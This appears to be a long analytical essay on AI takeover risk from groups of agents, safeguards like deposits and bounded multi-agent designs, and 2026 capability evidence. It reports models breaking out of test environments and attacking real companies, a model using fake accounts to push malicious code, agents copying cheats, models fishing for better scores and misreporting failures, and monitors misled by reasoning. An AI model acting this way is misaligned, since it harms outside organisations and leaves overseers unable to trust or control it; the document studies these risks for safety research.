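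Ngo expects the danger to depend mainly on how developers train the group's members. He finds it unclear whether a group or a single system would be safer under any given kind of training.

Whether a group is safer depends on the kind of catastrophe. A takeover requires a lasting aim, which a single AI might have from the start. A group would have to agree on one and keep it secret among many members, so it is probably less likely to attempt a takeover. But competing AI companies could cause a gradual loss of control without a common aim, even if each did what its owners asked. Any safety advantage a group has could also disappear over time, because a single AI that copied itself would become a group whose members might already agree.

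### Groups that include people

A group that includes people is harder to use for a harmful plan, since any of them might refuse to help or tell the police. Even one person who objects can change what others do. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers agreed with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the volunteers made only about a quarter as many mistakes. The warnings in Vaid's experiments had a similar effect on AI agents.

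But people often keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress disagreement. One of his main examples was the American government's decision to support the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in private memos, but he said little in the crucial meetings and later reproached himself for it.

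AI groups have a similar weakness. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Adding people to such a group wouldn't help much if they also didn't share what only they knew.

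People can't refuse to take part in a plan they don't know about, either. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to produce uranium for the first atomic bombs. Most didn't learn what their work was for until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups in which AI systems set the goals and hire people for narrow tasks would be especially hard to contain and oversee. Like most workers at Oak Ridge, the people hired might not know what their work was for. Secrets from the atomic project did leak to the Soviet Union, but through people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

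Karnofsky expects that AI systems could also recruit human allies with threats, deception, or promises to treat them well once AI is in charge. Human members are therefore a much better safeguard if they know what the whole group is doing and can safely report it to someone outside.

### Safeguards for groups

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a network of agents. Agents would trade in a specially designed market, with monitored gateways between it and the rest of the world. Each agent would have to meet basic standards, such as letting authorised people interrupt it. Overseers would watch the network for sudden gains in ability or concentrations of power. They would keep some of their measures secret so that agents couldn't stay just below the limit. Outside the market, there would be liability laws, compulsory insurance, and limits on how much computing power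 any group could accumulate.

The market would make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. Agents doing important jobs would leave a deposit and lose it if an overseer found that they had acted maliciously or carelessly. If an agent gains G by cheating, and overseers catch it with probability q and take back the gain as well as the deposit, then a deposit of D should deter it when:

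q × D > (1 − q) × G

If cheating is worth $1,000 and overseers catch half of all cheats, any deposit above $1,000 is enough. If they catch only 5%, the deposit must be more than $19,000, which many owners of honest agents might be unwilling to pay. The formula also assumes that agents respond to penalties. When Cahyono imposed a penalty without explaining it, two of his three models kept breaking the rule in at least 98% of episodes.

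Tomašev and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world could also give agents a way out. The agents might take far too many important actions for people to check. Careful agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. Whoever runs the central controls could misuse them, or a powerful group of agents could take them over.

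Even so, they suggest that a group may be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because people would regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align a mind they can't see into. That seems plausible for agents that do all their business inside the market, but regulating those transactions would do little to control agents that dealt with one another elsewhere.

Evans and colleagues doubt that developers can correct billions of agents one at a time using human feedback, so they would rely more on institutions with fixed roles, including digital equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies. A court can work with different judges, lawyers and jurors because everyone knows what each role requires. Evans and colleagues also want governments to use AI systems to check the AI systems of companies and other parts of government. For example, a labour department's AI might examine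 a company's hiring program for discrimination.

Separate roles are much less useful if the same model fills them all, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. An institution can also fail even when everyone in it does their job properly. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the system left the rejected work where other agents could learn from it, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats then cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and wants researchers to study whether deleting rejected cheats would stop them from spreading.

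Another proposal is to build teams of agents that each have limited abilities and access. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, give the example of an office assistant. A malicious web page could trick an agent into leaking private data if that agent can read the data, read untrusted web pages and send messages freely to the outside world, so no single agent should have all three abilities. Dividing them among agents reduces the harm that one agent's mistake can do. The team resembles Drexler's collection of services, but its designers would restrict each member on purpose and accept less general ability from the same computing power.

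Hyland and colleagues also consider the main objections. Simple agents can behave unpredictably as a group, and some work, such as complex strategic planning, may be hard to divide among specialists. Planning and persuasion are useful for ordinary work as well as for causing harm, so designers can't just remove them. If one coordinator had access to everything, it would become the kind of powerful single system the design is supposed to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting the coordinators too and having several check one another. This might work technically, but developers have little reason to sell less capable agents unless regulators or insurers require it.

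### What tests of single models miss

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Each of their simulated drivers would have passed a driving test in the country whose rules it had learned. A test without teammates would also have made the OpenAI model gpt-4.1 look fairly honest. In Vaid's experiments, the model cheated 9% of the time when its teammates' work contained no cheats, but 86% when that work contained one accepted cheat.

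Testing new agents in pairs might not reveal the problem either. Cahyono's agents followed the rule at first and learned to break it only after several episodes, even though the underlying models never changed. A safety test may therefore need to last long enough for agents to build up memories and habits.

A group can also have abilities that tests of single agents miss. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The team used about four times as much text and searched more of the code, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the parts they both searched. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so testing the agents independently would have missed most of what the team could find. A malicious person could also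 divide a harmful job among several models so that none of them saw enough of it to refuse.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the balance-of-power argument with a simulated economy in which agents work for different owners and can profit by acting together against them, but only if most of the agents join. Researchers could vary whether the agents' goals were closer to one another's or to their owners', and whether the agents were copies of one model or came from several developers. They would record how many agents joined, refused, warned the others or told an owner. The balance-of-power argument would gain support if most agents reported the scheme even when they stood to gain from it. If agents joined whenever their goals were closer to one another's than to their owners', Karnofsky's reply would look much stronger.

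The agents would need to work together for weeks and keep their memories, and some should start with a record of successful cooperation. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with more capable models, since older models may have failed to cooperate more from lack of skill than lack of willingness. The wording of the offer should vary too, because agents that refuse only when someone calls a scheme unfair would do little to stop conspirators who describe it more politely.

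Researchers could test whether a group is safer than a single system by comparing one strong model with a team of weaker ones that does equally well at the same long jobs. They would give both the same opportunities to misbehave and ask separate teams of overseers to detect the misbehaviour, stop it and retrain the agents. If overseers caught the group sooner but took longer to correct it, a group would be the better choice where early detection matters most, and a single system would be better where people can tolerate mistakes and fix them.

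## How close are the AI systems of 2026 to the levels these views describe?

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems that can do almost any job a person could do from a computer, while people who fear only superintelligence are worried about far more capable systems. As of December 2026, the best AI systems far surpass people in some fields but still fail at a lot of ordinary office work, so no single level describes them well.

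### Mathematics, software and office work

AI has made its most striking progress in mathematics. In November 2026, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard some algebraic calculations must be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

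In mathematics, then, AI may sometimes meet even Genewein and colleagues' standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts given ten years, but that standard applies to virtually all domains. Of Bostrom's six superpowers, present systems probably come closest to having hacking.

Progress in software has been almost as fast. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that this length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for the best model of 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. On average, it doubled every four to five months. Newer models often finish jobs that would take a person a day or more.

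An AI that succeeds at a task half the time is good enough for a programmer who can check the result and try again, but much less useful for a long plan that allows no second attempts. If such a plan had ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 0.1%. At 90% a step, it would be about 35%. Estimates of how close AI is to being able to take over should therefore account for reliability as well as the length of the tasks it can do.

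Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work. That is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and the staff had already begun to hand it over. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

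Results on freelance work are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Some of the improvement comes from better software around the models. AI still falls short on about five projects in six, which is too often for it to replace a freelancer.

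AI is weaker in the physical world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. AI systems would therefore still need people to run the power stations and chip factories they depend on.

Models are also poor at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it. The experts may sometimes be wrong. The result still matters for large groups of AI systems because, in Miles's model of choosing among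 ideas, a group gains little from a million plans if none of its members can tell which is best.

### Millions of copies, but not yet of a human-level worker

In Karnofsky's story, the developer of the first human-level AI can run hundreds of millions of copies as soon as training ends. If such a system arrived now, one company's hardware would probably support fewer. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article on Genewein and colleagues' report, describes a scenario that starts with 1,000 copies and grows tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. At that rate, the 7 million workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's hardware in late 2025 would become 100 million in a little over a year.

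People would therefore have longer to respond than in Karnofsky's story, and longer still if the first human-level system were expensive to run. Even so, the number of copies might match the population of a large country within only a few years.

Some people in the industry think human-level AI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. That may be fair under a definition based on exams or programming, but it isn't true under Karnofsky's definition, which covers almost any remote job.

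### The security-test incidents of 2026

Current AI systems can already do harm outside the places where their developers put them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

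Anthropic gave the fullest account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In all four, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the setup had connected it to the real internet.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
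|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise |
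| An unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic thought these were mostly accidents in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it instead blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

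Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records after changing what they saw. When Anthropic made the signs that the system was real clearer, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown only the same computer output were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and became much less likely to go ahead.

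Mythos 5 also looked for money during its attack to pay for a service it needed. This is a small example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but the model sought the money only for its exercise. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

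A separate incident is harder to reconcile with that reassuring description. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's findings about concealment don't cover this case. A plan to gain power would probably require the same skill at deception, although deceiving a stranger to complete a task isn't such a plan.

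None of these incidents came close to a takeover or a mass-casualty event. But they support the argument about access, because a connection that should not have existed turned an exercise into an attack on real companies. They also show that people can take a long time to notice. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic didn't discover the January case involving Opus 4.6 until August.

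Anthropic's tests found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. So a system can mislead its overseers even when nobody has found that it intends to, but overseers may do much better if they check its actions as well as its explanations.

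Newer models behaved better in a test based on the Mythos 5 incident, though the reason is uncertain. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training helped. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from models recognising that they are being tested. METR is investigating the four cases independently, which is useful because Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret them.

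### Would human-level AI quickly build superintelligence?

Some people think it hardly matters whether human-level AI could defeat humanity, because it would soon build something that could. Once a model can do the work of an AI researcher, a company can run a huge number of copies to develop a better model. That model is also better at research, so the process repeats. If this took only a few months, the world would spend very little time with AI that was only as able as people.

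AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Clark says that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code too. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, though an intern usually works on someone else's idea.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could come up with a new training technique themselves. Researchers had recently published a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a technique that would beat an existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure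 to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used these agents would have to check all of their research, which would cancel much of the time saved. Newer models came closer to matching the human technique but still fell short, and they had probably learned about it in training.

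The test covered only one technique, so AI might do better at rediscovering others. Owen and Bye say that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) examined a whole company instead of one project. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and investment.

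About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. How much this slows progress depends on how long the person spends. If each of those changes took as much human time as before, automating the other 12% completely would make programming only about 14% faster. If each took a tenth as much, programming could be about 11 times as fast. Research would still speed up much less, because programming is only part of it and large training runs would take just as long as before.

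On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with his company's report. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models.

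Both statements could be true. Suppose AI tools make researchers 20% more productive each year, but improvements also take 20% more work to find. AI would then be a major reason for the progress, but progress would be no faster than before. Companies can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report includes measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But it described one company at one time, and Kavukcuoglu's remark is a reason to look closely at the next report.

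FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that this will change by late 2027. That is high enough to take the argument seriously, although crossing a company's threshold would not by itself mean that superintelligence was months away. The limits on parallel research that Trammell describes could still slow progress.

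Even if superintelligence followed quickly, the danger from human-level AI would still matter, because human-level systems would do most of the work of building it. If they had aims hostile to people, they might not need to defeat anyone themselves, because they could give the next model their own aims and let it take over. But they might have trouble making a more capable model share those aims, just as people do, and so could have reason to delay building it.

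### What researchers expect in the next few years

Hardly any researchers think that the models of 2026 could take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without human help. Researchers disagree mainly about what happens next.

Paul Christiano, who is among the most worried, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* He fears that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat the scoring. Fable 5's search for lucky results fits this concern very well. It is much weaker evidence that a model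 would try to take control, because cheating on a task is very different from trying to overthrow a government.

METR's measurements help explain why three years could seem long enough. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every four to five months, in three more years it would grow from 12 hours to about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Such a system might be able to carry out a long plan. But the trend could slow, and it was measured mostly on software tasks with clear results.

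In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk but put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. These estimates are compatible because a model that makes reckless mistakes during a test does limited damage if it can't carry out long plans or survive without human help, but a much more capable model with the same faults could be very dangerous.

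Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that forecasts of explosive progress depend on automating AI research, but most evidence that this is close comes from narrow tasks with easily checked results. In its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of a strong unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the paper's original authors graded the results and rejected both.

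The sceptics are right that success at checkable tasks shows little about judgement, and Epoch AI's tests and *TASTE* support them. But AI's weak judgement in 2026 is poor evidence of how good its judgement will be in 2029. Someone who saw AI's many embarrassing mistakes in mathematics in 2023 might have concluded that proving the Riemann hypothesis was decades away. Whether Christiano's estimate of three years or the sceptics' estimate of decades is closer depends mostly on whether AI's judgement improves as quickly as its mathematics did, and nobody can reliably predict that.

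### Signs that AI has reached a level

Since "human-level" and "superintelligent" are both approximate terms, it helps to decide in advance what would count as reaching them.

| Level | What would show that AI had reached it | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human-level remote worker | Employers in many fields give an AI a whole job for months and accept its work as often as a good employee's | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard |
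| Automated AI research | Agents match many human discoveries they have never seen, and progress accelerates by more than extra computing power and staff can explain | At most 15% of the gain from one discovery; no significant acceleration at Google DeepMind |
| A collective superintelligence | A group of AI systems far outperforms the best companies and research fields at most kinds of work, including work with no quick check | Extraordinary results in mathematics, but not in most fields |
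| Dependence that people can't easily reverse | Essential services fail, or take much longer to recover each year, when staff practise working without AI | Few organisations have published such tests |

Epoch AI has made a more detailed list for AI research, which divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The tasks with the lowest ratings may matter most. If sixty tasks took equal amounts of time and AI did 54 of them instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast, because the other six would still take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Progress on those six would be a better warning than another high score on a task that AI already does well.

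Outsiders may learn late that AI systems have reached a new level, because the leading companies have stronger models than those they sell. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an unreleased model about as capable as Mythos 5. Outsiders would learn more from regular reports on how companies use their internal models than from tests of public models alone.

The ability to take over is harder to test, because nobody can safely let an AI try. Researchers could instead use closed simulations to test each part of that ability separately: whether agents can carry out a plan for weeks while other AI systems oppose them, recover when a step fails, and hide the plan from overseers who know what to look for. An agent that reliably did all of this would be a serious warning, even if it was still bad at designing charts.
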